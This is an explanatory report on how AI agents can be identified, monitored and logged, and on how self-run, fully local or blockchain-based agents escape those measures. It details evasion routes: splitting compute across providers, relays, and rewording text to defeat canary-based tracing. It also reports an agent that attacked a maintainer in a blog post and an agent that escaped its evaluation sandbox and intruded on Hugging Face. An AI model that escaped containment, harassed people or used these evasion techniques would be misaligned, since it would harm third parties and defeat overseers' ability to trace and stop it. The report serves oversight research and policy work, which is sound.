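# How locally run and decentralized AI agents escape visibility measures

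## What do the visibility measures show, and why do they depend on a deployer?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through software tools with little human supervision. For example, an agent might compare fares, pick a flight and pay for it, where a chatbot would only suggest flights. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) use "visibility" to mean information about who uses AI agents, and where, why and how. They assess three ways for outsiders to get this information: identifiers that mark an agent's actions, monitoring of those actions as they happen, and logs that can be checked later. All three work best when a company runs the agent for its customers. When people run agents themselves, there may be no company that can do any of this.

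The risks behind the proposal come mostly from agents acting with little human involvement. An agent can take several consequential steps before anybody notices, and a group that lacks the expertise to develop a dangerous chemical might one day use an agent that has it. Other harms build up slowly, such as a hiring agent's bias that shows only across many recruits. Harms can also arise from interactions between agents, as in the 2010 flash crash, when automated trading programs reacted to one another in a feedback loop.

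### The parties around an agent

Most current agents are built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text. Chan and colleagues do not count the model alone as an agent. It becomes part of one when a surrounding program, the scaffolding, calls it repeatedly, keeps notes for it and carries out the actions it proposes.

Whoever builds the model or the scaffolding is a developer. The deployer is the company that runs an agent, or the model at its centre, and serves it to users. The two can be different companies: Microsoft built OpenAI's GPT-4 into its own products without having developed it. A company that runs a model and answers requests to it over the internet is a model host. It counts as a deployer too, even where its customers supply all the scaffolding. A compute provider rents out the computers on which models and agents run, and a service provider is the party behind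 a website, bank, code repository or other tool that an agent uses. That leaves the operator, the person or organisation that sets the agent going and gives it its goals. (Chan and colleagues write "user".)

"Deployer" and "operator" have different meanings in European law. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The Act uses "operator" to cover providers, deployers, importers, distributors and some others. A firm that books staff travel through another company's agent is therefore a deployer under the Act, whereas Chan and colleagues use the word for the company that runs the agent.

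### One trip, seen from three places

*Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (Dent, 2026) describes an agent that books trips, concert tickets and restaurants. Suppose a traveller asks a similar agent for a return flight to Lisbon in May for under 400 euros, and the travel company runs both the agent and its model on its own servers. The agent searches several airlines, reads the fares that come back, chooses a flight, and sends a booking request and a payment.

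The travel company is the deployer, and all of those messages pass through its machines. The airline sees the searches on its own site, the passenger's name, the booking and the payment. It does not see the 400-euro ceiling or the rival fares the agent turned down, and unless something marks the request, it may not know software made it. The bank that issued the traveller's card sees the least, perhaps only an amount, a merchant and a time.

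An airline may want more than that for commercial reasons. *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* (Stoltz, 2026) reports that United Airlines has banned AI agents from booking flights for customers. Such a ban is hard to apply to an agent that looks like any other customer.

### Identifiers and the agent card

An agent identifier is a mark or credential showing that an agent, or one particular agent, is taking part in an interaction. The deployer attaches it to the agent's output. It could be a watermark on an image or, for the Lisbon booking, a header, which is a short text field sent with a request to a website. The deployer does not have to mark everything, and marking a purchase matters more than marking a fare search.

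Somebody also has to decide who can read the mark: the airline, the bank, both, or other agents as well. The mark can be more or less specific. A notice that an agent is involved would be enough for an airline that wants to turn agents away. An identifier unique to one agent also helps with attribution, which means tracing an observed action to the operator or account responsible. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, a blog summary of the paper of the same title, Chan describes a deployer that sends a bank a unique ID when its agent makes a transaction. Unique identifiers may need cryptography, since anyone can copy a plain line of text.

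The agent card adds further facts to the identifier. It can describe the underlying system, including safety test results, earlier incidents, and the other models it builds on. It can also list the particular agent's goal, tools, permissions, and any set lifetime. Finally, it can name the people and companies involved, including the user, the developers and the compute provider. For the Lisbon trip, the card might record that the agent may buy one ticket and spend no more than 400 euros, so a bank that could read it would have grounds to query a payment of 900 euros. A regulator with reports of a scam could use the identifier to find the card, and the card to find a deployer able to investigate the agent or shut it down. A more detailed card is more useful but also more intrusive, so Chan and colleagues would match the level of detail to the risk of the activity.

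Identification of AI agents was patchy at the end of 2025. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covered 30 widely used agents. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Only seven came with the stable name strings and network addresses that let a website check where a request comes from. Six presented themselves to websites as something like an ordinary Chrome browser. One, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically, so websites could verify them with a public key. All of these agents were company products with a deployer who could attach an identifier, so having a deployer makes identification possible but does not guarantee it.

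### Monitoring as the agent acts

Real-time monitoring means checking an agent's activity as it happens, so that somebody can flag or stop a problem. Because agents act quickly, software has to do most of the checking. It suits clear rules, such as limits on spending or tools, caps on use, and bans on leaking sensitive information. If the Lisbon agent tries to pay 640 euros, the deployer's system can hold the payment until the traveller agrees, much as a bank holds a suspicious transfer.

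None of this requires a stored record. Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter in a messaging app, which can delete a harmful message immediately without anyone keeping the chat. The system compares the action with the rule and can then discard the data about the action. This is a considerable advantage for business customers worried about their secrets.

Monitoring without a record can work when a single action breaks a rule, but it works much less well when the harm lies in a pattern. If a thief books thirty flights with thirty stolen cards from thirty accounts, each booking looks ordinary. Chan and colleagues propose monitoring that combines information from many agents, for example to detect signs of price-fixing, but comparing agents' conduct requires keeping some information about each. AI companies have since run into the same difficulty. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for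 frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing safety systems for customers who store nothing with it evaluate each interaction individually, and that some serious risks appear only across several. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* goes further, saying that analysing each interaction separately and then discarding the data is not enough against the most sophisticated misuse.

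Payment companies, like deployers, can monitor agents in real time. FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026) describes a demonstration, announced by four companies in November 2026, in which an agent found, booked and paid for a real flight. The traveller approved the flight and the price, a separate firm held the card number so that the agent never saw it, and Mastercard's system tied the approval to the transaction. If the two had not matched, the payment would not have gone through. This monitoring covered the purchase but nothing the agent did before it.

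### Logs, and how long they last

An activity log records some of an agent's inputs and outputs for later investigation. It can be a summary or a full transcript, and can include the agent's tool calls, written reasoning and memory changes. Chan and colleagues don't specify how long to keep a log. Their argument gives reason to keep it for a long time, because an agent's effects may surface after it has stopped running, and because a user may start a second agent to continue the first one's work, in which case investigators would need both logs.

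Current retention periods are much shorter. By default, OpenAI keeps its API abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, unless the law or a safety need requires longer. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company by default keeps prompts and responses from its most capable models for at least 30 days and then deletes them, with similar exceptions. A flight booked in March for May could go wrong after either company had deleted its copy, and an investigator would then depend on the travel company having kept its own.

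The table sets out what each party to the Lisbon trip could do.

| | Travel company (deployer) | Airline | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Attaches it to booking and payment requests | Reads it, and may refuse requests that lack it | Reads it if it travels with the payment |
| Monitoring | Checks every step against the traveller's limits | Checks searches and bookings on its own site | Checks the payment for signs of fraud |
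| Log | Can cover everything from first request to ticket | Covers its own searches and sales | Covers the payment |

The airline and the bank can each monitor and log their own part of the transaction without help, but they cannot reconstruct the whole transaction. If the ticket turns out to be for the wrong Saturday, the airline has a record of a valid sale and the bank has a record of a valid payment. Only the travel company's log could show whether the traveller typed the wrong date or the agent misread the right one.

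### The case for starting with deployers

Chan and colleagues give three reasons for building the measures around deployers. Deployers can already see the inputs and outputs of the systems they run, so they can attach identifiers, monitor activity and keep logs. In 2024 the most capable models were available only through deployers. And many users would find a deployer's service easier than setting up and running an agent themselves.

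A deployer can see an agent's inputs and outputs because it runs the software, and this is true of any agent that has a deployer. The other two reasons concern how many agents have a deployer. They were observations about the market in 2024, and the paper uses them to estimate that deployers "likely constitute a substantial fraction" of agent activity. If good models become free to download, or running an agent at home becomes easy, deployers will see as much of their own agents as before, but those agents will make up a smaller share of all agent activity.

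The agent index later gave the market argument some support, since nearly all of its 30 agents relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. But Staufer and colleagues chose prominent products that need little set-up and left out frameworks for building one's own agent, so their sample could hardly have shown a shift towards agents that people assemble and run themselves.

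### What deployers do not see

Even where an agent has a deployer, the deployer may have chosen not to log its activity. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that some deployers let business customers use models without any logging of inputs or outputs, and with the option of turning off safety filters. OpenAI still lets approved customers exclude their content from its abuse-monitoring logs. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic required 30 days' data retention from business customers using its most capable models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts the two companies' approaches. Anthropic now offers some eligible customers a temporary exemption for internal business uses, though its real-time checks still apply to all traffic. In the longer term, it plans to let customers hold the stored data in their own cloud accounts and receive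 automated warnings directly. An investigator might then have to request the logs from the organisation under investigation.

Regardless of privacy settings, a model host may also be unable to link an agent's requests to one another or learn what they led to. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares the company's view of its own programming agent, Claude Code, with its view of the agents that customers build on its models. Its researchers could follow whole Claude Code sessions, but they had no reliable way to link separate requests from customers' agents into sessions, so they analysed nearly a million tool calls one at a time. Some of those calls ordered financial trades, and the researchers could not determine whether the trades were executed. If the travel company rented its model from such a host, the host might see the instruction to buy the Lisbon ticket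 but never learn whether the airline issued it.

More complete records would create privacy risks. When an agent does a person's shopping, correspondence and banking, a record of the agent's activity is close to a record of the person's, and a deployer holds many such records in one place. Chan and colleagues worry that companies or governments could use them for surveillance. Partly for that reason, they call for more work on how the measures would operate and how to limit the harm, rather than for immediate adoption.

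Chan and colleagues also say plainly that some agents will "bypass deployers". An operator can run the agent's program itself, which makes it a self-run agent, and still send requests to a company's model. Or the operator can download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can run, and put it on rented computers or on their own. The agent is fully local if both it and the model run on hardware the operator controls. Many people would do this for ordinary reasons, but Chan and colleagues point out that a malicious actor could do it specifically to avoid detection by the authorities.

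## Which agents escape, and how common are they?

Suppose the traveller from the Lisbon example stops using the travel company's agent and runs one at home with OpenClaw, a free program that works with either a company's model or a downloaded one. The searches, booking and payment stay the same, but no travel company handles all the messages any more. What anyone else can still see depends mostly on where the model runs.

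### The same trip in four set-ups

The easiest arrangement is to run the agent's program on a laptop and send each step to one company's model. The model host then receives the instruction, the 400-euro ceiling, the fares and the agent's reasons for picking one, and it can check and log this text as it arrives. It cannot add an identifier to the booking request, because its model only sends text back to the laptop. The traveller's own program would have to add one before the laptop contacts the airline. The travel company could hold a suspicious payment, but the model host can only refuse to produce the next step.

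Outsiders have much less to go on. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study for Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, examined what traces agents leave for people with no special access. When a self-run agent uses a hosted model, every reasoning step produces an encrypted connection to one of the host's known internet addresses. A cybersecurity director interviewed for the study called watching for such connections "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". But the study also points out that software developers now produce so much of the same traffic that its volume alone reveals little. A connection also shows only that somebody used a model, not that an agent took a particular action, such as buying a ticket.

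The traveller could also divide the work among several hosts, using a cheap model to read the fares and a better one to fill in the payment form. The program then determines how much each host learns. A hosted model generally retains nothing between requests, so the program has to send whatever background the model needs. A carelessly written program will give each new host the whole conversation, while a careful one sends only the step at hand. The host that fills in the form might then see a name, a card number and a price of 380 euros, with no sign that the traveller had set a limit. Chan and colleagues anticipated agents of this kind in 2024, noting that each company's system might seem too minor on its own to justify any visibility measures.

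A traveller who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a rented server does not use a model host. The compute provider still has records of the customer's payments and which machines they used, but nobody sends it the request for a flight. But many companies also host open-weight models, and an agent that calls one of those is as visible to its host as an agent that calls GPT or Claude.

A fully local agent involves no account or bill, and no other company sees its reasoning. Bollinger and colleagues judge the traces visible from outside to be "close to zero". If the agent books a flight, the airline and the bank keep their usual records, but a software engineer interviewed for the study said that a local agent's traces look the same as those of a person using the same machine. The researchers list two other possible traces, faults that an agent introduces into public software and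 data that it leaks, but a flight-booking agent would probably leave neither. They based this part of the study on published work and only four interviews, and they say that nobody has yet checked their methods against a confirmed case of an AI system out of control.

| Set-up | Model host | Compute provider | Airline and bank | Fullest record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-run agent, one hosted model | Receives most of what the agent reads and decides | None, if the program runs on a laptop | Each sees its own part | On the laptop, with much of it also at the host |
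| Self-run agent, several hosted models | Each receives some of the steps | None, if the program runs on a laptop | Each sees its own part | On the laptop |
| Open-weight model on rented servers | None | Knows the account, the payments and the machines in use | Each sees its own part | On the rented server, under the traveller's control |
| Fully local agent | None | None | Each sees its own part | On the traveller's own hardware |

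An operator can also give up control of an agent. A program on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain, keeps running under its original rules if nobody has the right to change them. Sealed hardware similarly prevents a machine's owner from reading or changing the program inside. Even the operator may be unable to correct an agent in either place, so finding the operator might not be enough to stop the agent. Blockchains publish their transactions, but an open-source intelligence specialist told Bollinger and colleagues that analysts risk reading too much into what those records reveal about a particular agent.

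### Why operators cannot simply monitor themselves

The operator holds the fullest record, so one could ask the operator to do the deployer's job of attaching an identifier, enforcing the spending limit and keeping a log. Many operators would have reasons to agree. A traveller whose agent booked the wrong Saturday would want to know why, and a business might need records for its auditors. Chan and colleagues suggest voluntary standards for this but concede that these might give no visibility into malicious use.

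That is a large concession, because misuse is one of the main reasons for wanting visibility. If a thief uses an agent to book flights with stolen cards, self-monitoring makes him responsible for reporting himself. He can delete the spending limit from the program, leave out the identifier and keep no log. He can also choose a model that refuses fewer requests. Bollinger and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Sokhansani of 8,608 online repositories of models that people had modified to weaken their safety training. The modified models complied with 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for the originals. People had downloaded the modified models 43.1 million times, though one person can account for many downloads.

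Even when an operator produces a log, it is weak evidence, because it is an ordinary file on the operator's own machine. The operator can delete an entry, change a date or write the whole log afterwards. Cryptography helps a little. If the program sends an outsider a short fingerprint of each entry as it is written, the outsider can later check whether the entry has been changed. But the operator can still leave an action out or record a false one from the start.

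Bollinger and colleagues point to a sturdier record. The core of the operating system can log every file that a program opens and every process that it starts, and this log would stay intact if an agent tampered with its own. However, an operator who administers the machine can switch the recording off or edit the result, and an investigator cannot read it without access to the machine.

### The MJ Rathbun case

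A case from February 2026 shows how far an investigator can get without a deployer's records. An agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected the change, and the agent published a 1,100-word attack on him on its blog. Shambaugh describes the case in a series of posts on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

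At first nobody knew whose agent it was. A reader showed Shambaugh how to reconstruct its activity from public data on GitHub, the code-sharing site where it worked. He found 59 hours of continuous activity, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, with the attack published eight hours in. This was good evidence that software was doing the work, but it did not show who owned the agent, and Shambaugh called it "untraceable".

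The operator came forward anonymously after six days. In a later post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh reports the operator's explanation that the agent ran on OpenClaw in a virtual machine, isolated from the operator's personal data, and had its own accounts. The operator described it as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator also reported switching between several models from several companies so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing.

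If the operator's account is true, MJ Rathbun used hosted models, so it was not a fully local agent, and at least one company probably received the text in which it composed its attack. That did not help Shambaugh, who had only public data and did not know which companies to ask. A self-run program with its own accounts was hard enough to trace that its operator could stay hidden from the public without running the model at home. A court or the police might have got further by going through the model hosts.

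The case also shows how much remains uncertain when the operator supplies the evidence. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and claimed to have mostly sent the agent replies of five to ten words. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without its operator's instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. He cited the long unbroken run of activity and the speed at which the agent produced long posts as evidence of autonomy, but noted that the operator's post, including a copy of the file that set the agent's personality, might be made up.

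The agent's blog had published a copy of the same file, identical except that the last several lines were missing. The match proves little, because the operator could also post to that blog. Only GitHub held a record of the agent's actions that the operator could not rewrite, and it did not include the messages between the operator and the agent. A deployer's log of those messages could have provided strong evidence of whether the operator ordered the attack.

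### Counting the machines

Agents that run on their operators' machines are hard to count for the same reasons they are hard to see. One of the few large measurements comes from security researchers at SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that maps internet-connected devices. They looked for Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models on one's own hardware. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet, where a scan can find it.

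SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, reports that 293 days of scanning found 175,108 reachable hosts in 130 countries. Over 48% advertised tool use, meaning that their models could call other software as an agent does. Thirty-six percent of the hosts appeared only once, while a persistent core of about 23,000 generated most of the recorded activity.

The hosts were in homes as well as data centres. In a broad grouping, the largest cloud companies accounted for 32% of the hosts, and telecom or residential networks for another 32%. The researchers could not classify 16% to 19% of the hosts by type of network, depending on the method. Even when they could identify a home connection, they had a network address but not the operator's name.

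These figures measure the number of self-run agents only indirectly and could be too high or too low. The 48% includes every host that can use tools, even one that a hobbyist uses only to answer questions. But the scan missed every machine closed to the internet, which is Ollama's default setting and one that anyone trying to avoid attention would keep. It also left out other programs for running models, and it could not have found an agent like MJ Rathbun, which did not need a model on its own machine.

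Open hosts also make attribution harder. SentinelLABS warns that a stranger can send work to an unprotected host for free while its owner pays for the electricity. An investigator who traced an agent's model to someone's home might therefore find a victim instead of the operator.

### Do the best models still come only through deployers?

The most capable models are still available only through deployers, as Chan and colleagues observed, but the best open-weight models are only months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index designed to put old and new ones on the same scale. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot, scored 337, a level that an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo,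 was 177 days behind.

Part of that lag depends on when it is measured. Raschka counts the days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score, so the lag grows daily until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The comparison also leaves out models that companies have built but not released, so the true lag could be longer.

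Other estimates of the lag vary with the ability measured. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress, gives a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities as of October 2026. For general capability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government institute's estimate of four to seven months, also for cyber capabilities. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months for the length of task a model can complete, perhaps the measure closest to an agent's work. Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's for general capability.

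All of these may make open-weight models look somewhat better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. This may be because developers tune open-weight models to the public tests.

Even if open-weight models lagged the leading model by ten months, that would do little to keep operators running their agents through deployers. An operator in late 2026 can download a model far better than anything a deployer offered in 2024, and a model that trails the leader can still be dangerous. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

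However, downloading a model is easier than running it. *Are local LLMs worth it?* (Hegghammer, 2026) puts the cost of a private installation for the largest open-weight models at £30,000 to £40,000, because they need far more memory than a home computer has. A business or a well-funded criminal group could pay that. Most people who want a fully local agent have to use a smaller model, so the lag that matters for them is that of smaller models.

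The figures for home computers are older and less certain. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models that can run on a single top-end gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 matched the best models of six to twelve months earlier. It warned that the lag in real use might be longer, since developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests. The finding also predates the wide use of agents, which need models that can handle tools reliably over many steps.

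Hegghammer, an academic who works with jihadi propaganda and wanted to process it privately, spent £1,500 on two used graphics cards in 2024. By October 2026, he judged the best model they could run at a decent speed to be stronger than any ChatGPT model from before 2025. If he is right, it was less than 22 months behind OpenAI, though he does not say how much less. He thinks it could do perhaps 70% of the tasks he uses agents for. But the gap between home and data-centre models had widened once agents arrived in late 2025. He was also reluctant to rely on the home model for anything urgent and important, because he could not always tell in advance which tasks it would fail.

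He now uses a company-hosted open-weight model for almost everything. Such models cost him a tenth to a twentieth as much as the leading commercial ones. Most of the people who spoke to Bollinger and colleagues about infrastructure expected the same pattern, with the agent's program running on a local machine and the model doing its reasoning in a data centre. One of them described models on hardware costing under $5,000 as "really not that smart", and said that memory prices had tripled between 2024 and early 2026, which makes running a model at home even less attractive.

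Of Chan and colleagues' two observations about the market, the one about convenience has held up better than the one about capability. Convenience probably keeps most self-run agents connected to a model host, though none of these sources measures the share. But someone trying to avoid detection cares less about convenience and may accept a slower agent that fails at three tasks in ten, and the tasks it can do may well include booking a flight.

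## Can the suppliers of computing see what deployers cannot?

An operator who downloads a model and runs it on rented servers has no deployer, but a compute provider still supplies the servers. Chan and colleagues propose that this provider take on part of the deployer's role. It would notice when a customer used an unusually large amount of computing, work out whether the customer was running agents, and if so, ask for proof that visibility measures were in place. They concentrate on large deployments because an operator with thousands of agents can do more harm than one with a single agent, and because thousands of agents use enough hardware to stand out. But they give the proposal only one paragraph and do not explain how a provider would recognise an agent.

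### What billing and hardware use reveal

A compute provider can easily see how much computing a customer rents. It charges by the machine and the hour, so it knows which account is renting how many graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most large models), where, and since when. It can also measure how busy the chips are and how much data enters and leaves, without reading the data.

These measurements can probably separate a customer who is training a model from one who is using it. Training usually keeps a large block of connected chips busy for days or weeks, while the load from answering requests rises and falls with demand. The measurements are much less useful for identifying agents, because a model that directs an agent reads and produces text just as a model in a chat window does. The load on the chips is no higher when a program uses that text to buy a ticket than when it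 shows the text to a person.

Timing is a weak clue that a server is running agents. Interviewees told Bollinger and colleagues that agents running day and night depart from human schedules, but so does a chatbot with users in several time zones. The provider could also look at which addresses a server contacts, but one that connects to airlines and banks all day may be running agents or an ordinary price-comparison site. A security engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that the industry had spent years trying to flag odd server behaviour automatically and "never really succeeded at that".

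The provider could ask the customer, but it would have to judge the answer. A customer might show a sample of the logs or the code that attaches identifiers, but this would prove only that the measures existed on the day of the check. Software attestation, in which a machine produces a signed statement of the program it has loaded, could show that a logging program was still there, but not that every agent's actions passed through it.

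### Who needs a provider at all

Whether an operator needs to rent anything depends mostly on memory. A model's parameters have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it, and the space they take is

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often release models with 16 bits per parameter, and users can compress them to 4 bits with some loss of quality. A model with 14 billion parameters at 4 bits takes 14 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 7 billion bytes, or 7 GB. That fits on a home graphics card with 12 or 16 GB and leaves memory for the text the agent is working on. A model with a trillion parameters takes 500 GB at 4 bits. If each data-centre GPU has 80 GB, the parameters alone fill more than six of them, so the operator needs a server with eight. This roughly agrees with the estimate a cybersecurity director gave Bollinger and colleagues, that the most capable systems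 need at least eight to sixteen GPUs and some designs need 72 or more.

Suppose every cloud company agrees to question customers who rent more than 100 GPUs. An operator who rents 30 eight-GPU servers from one company to run a fleet of agents has 240 GPUs and is questioned. If the same operator rents ten servers from each of three companies, each company sees only 80 GPUs and none of them asks questions. Dividing the fleet is easy because each server holds a complete copy of the model and can work without the others. Training a single large model is harder to divide because the chips must exchange data constantly. An operator who runs one trillion-parameter agent rents eight GPUs, far below the limit, and one who runs a 14-billion-parameter agent at home rents none.

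Lowering the limit to eight GPUs would catch the single large agent, along with every university group and start-up that rents a server. It would still miss the agent at home. Competing companies would have to pool their customer records to catch the divided fleet.

### Knowing who the customer is

A provider could know who its customers are even if it cannot tell what they are running. If an airline traced a fraudulent booking to a rented server, the provider could give the customer's verified name to investigators with the legal authority to request it.

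The United States has been considering such a requirement since an executive order of January 2021. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule that would make American companies that rent out computing verify the identity of their foreign customers, but not their American ones. Public comment closed on 29 April 2024, and the rule appears to have remained a proposal. Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity Regulation in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, an entry in a policy tracker, lists no later step, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy collected in March 2025, describes the rule as not yet enacted.

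The proposal might not have achieved much on its own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products* argues that checking identity mainly at signup would cost providers a good deal without a proportionate reduction in risk. The institute prefers that providers manage risk for as long as an account exists. It also develops the proposal's idea of a consortium of providers that share data. Something like this would be needed to detect a fleet of agents split between clouds.

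A different American rule, in effect since 19 November 2026, now makes some data centres look closely at their customers. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, presents it as a way to stop companies from getting round limits on chip exports by renting the chips in a third country. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that American export controls previously did not bar data centres from giving customers remote access to chips they could not have bought without a licence.

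Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the new test. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The unit combines a chip's speed with the number of bits it handles in each calculation. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre GPU, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. The eight-GPU server that runs one very large model would account for about 1% of the threshold.

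The rule counts linked data centres together if they share work as a single unit, which stops one company from splitting a large customer's work among its own buildings. A customer that rented from two unconnected companies would probably still be counted as two smaller customers. The rule also depends on where a customer's parent company is based, so a data centre can comply fully without learning whether anyone is running an agent.

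### Tracing an agent through its model host

Model hosts can see more than compute providers because they receive the text of an agent's requests and know which account sent them. But they have difficulty working out which requests led to a particular event elsewhere.

A 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, shows how hard it can be to trace an agent to the company running it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent escaped from the closed environment where the company was evaluating it and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack and began to reconstruct it, while OpenAI separately noticed strange activity in its evaluation. Nobody established whose agent it was until the two investigations connected. Although OpenAI was the agent's developer, deployer and operator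 and had its own records of the evaluation, Hugging Face had no standard way to tell from the attack traffic that it should contact OpenAI.

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to make that connection deliberately. Suppose an airline finds an agent booking flights with stolen cards. An authorised party, such as the police or the airline's abuse team, places something distinctive, perhaps an invented fare code, in a page the agent is about to read. The agent's program passes the page to its model, so the code appears in the model host's log. The authorised party notes when the agent read the page and asks each participating host to search its log for the few minutes around that time. A host that finds the code can identify the account, warn or suspend the customer, and hand over the name if the law requires it.

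This works only while the agent is active and somebody can predict what it will read. An agent that accepts messages is easy to reach, but if it chooses its own targets, the authorised party has to guess where it will go next. A code the agent never reads produces no evidence. The MJ Rathbun agent might have been a good candidate, since it worked in public on GitHub and read replies there. But its operator claimed to switch between several companies' models, so investigators would have needed the right host to take part.

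An invented code is enough when the operator is not trying to hide. In tests with simulated conversations and hacking exercises, a simple text search recovered every code that had reached the model. Some codes may not reach it, because many programs trim or summarise a web page first. A careful criminal could also destroy the code by having a second program reword everything before the model host sees it.

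For such operators, Chocron and colleagues hide the signal in the meaning of the text. In conversations, they choose five writing patterns at random from a list of 30 and rewrite the messages to the agent so that they show all five. The host uses a classifier, a small model trained to recognise these patterns, and reports any session in which the classifier finds at least three. Each pattern is common, but the combination is less common, and the operator does not know which five to look for.

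They tested this in three settings: invented conversations, real web pages from a public archive, and an agent attempting 15 purpose-built hacking challenges. The table shows the results with five hidden properties. The evasion columns show the share of marked sessions that the search still found, and the last column shows the share of unmarked sessions that it wrongly matched.

| Setting | Properties needed for a match | No evasion | Operator rewords everything | Operator rewrites every property on the full list | False matches |
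|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking challenges | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Ordinary rewording does not defeat the method, but an operator who knows the full list of properties can evade it much more effectively, especially in conversations. Using more properties makes evasion harder. With nine, the search still found 84.7% of conversations after the same targeted rewriting, which also removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers that an agent might need. An operator who instead discarded every suspicious session would lose a lot of ordinary work, including 84% of unmarked conversations at one of the stricter settings.

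Even a low false-match rate produces many false matches on a large host. If a host had 100,000 conversations active in the search window, a rate of 1.5% would produce 1,500 false matches alongside the real one. The stricter setting, which requires six of nine properties, cuts the rate to 0.2%, but that still means 200 false matches, and the search then finds only 79% of marked conversations. Chocron and colleagues sensibly treat the result as a ranked list for people to review. Some of the measurements are also rough. The false-match rate for hacking is based on only 150 sessions, and the marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

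Chocron and colleagues' method covers open-weight models hosted by a company, and they give OpenRouter and Fireworks AI as examples. They exclude agents whose models run entirely on infrastructure the operator controls. The method would also miss an operator who ran a downloaded model on a rented server, because the compute provider has no log of the model's inputs to search. The same is true of a customer whose host had agreed to store nothing.

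### Watching connections and machines

An observer who cannot search a host's logs may still see that a machine is connecting to the host. A cybersecurity director interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues called watching for such connections the most reliable detection strategy. The director was one of only four people interviewed about infrastructure, out of 14 for the whole study, but the study's summary presents much the same judgement as a finding. Another of the four thought it "futile" to try to tell agents from people by their technical traces, and recommended monitoring agents with the security practices that defenders already use against human attackers.

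The director's argument is strongest for the largest models, because they need hardware that few operators own. It is weaker for smaller open-weight models, which many companies host, and it fails for a fully local agent. An operator can also send requests through a relay, a server at an unrelated web address that forwards them to the model host. An observer who checks traffic against a list of known hosts would miss the connection.

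An employer can go further, because it controls the machines its staff use. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes a free detector, published in November 2026, for agents that employees run on company Windows computers without permission. Every hour it checks which programs are connected to AI services and whether they also run commands. It also looks at settings and installed software, but does not read what anyone writes. If it finds an agent, it notifies the user and leaves the agent running.

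Identifying the AI service was essential for telling agents from harmless programs. Canale and Soulis wrote 12 artificial agents and, for three of them, a twin that behaved identically but contacted an ordinary service, such as an index of software packages. Two simpler rules that looked only at behaviour flagged all three twins. The new detector flagged neither the twins nor any of six other harmless tasks. In five rounds with ordinary user rights, it caught each of the 12 agents at least three times, and two of them only three times. One of the 12 used a stand-in for a model running on the same computer, a setup that no compute provider or model host could have seen.

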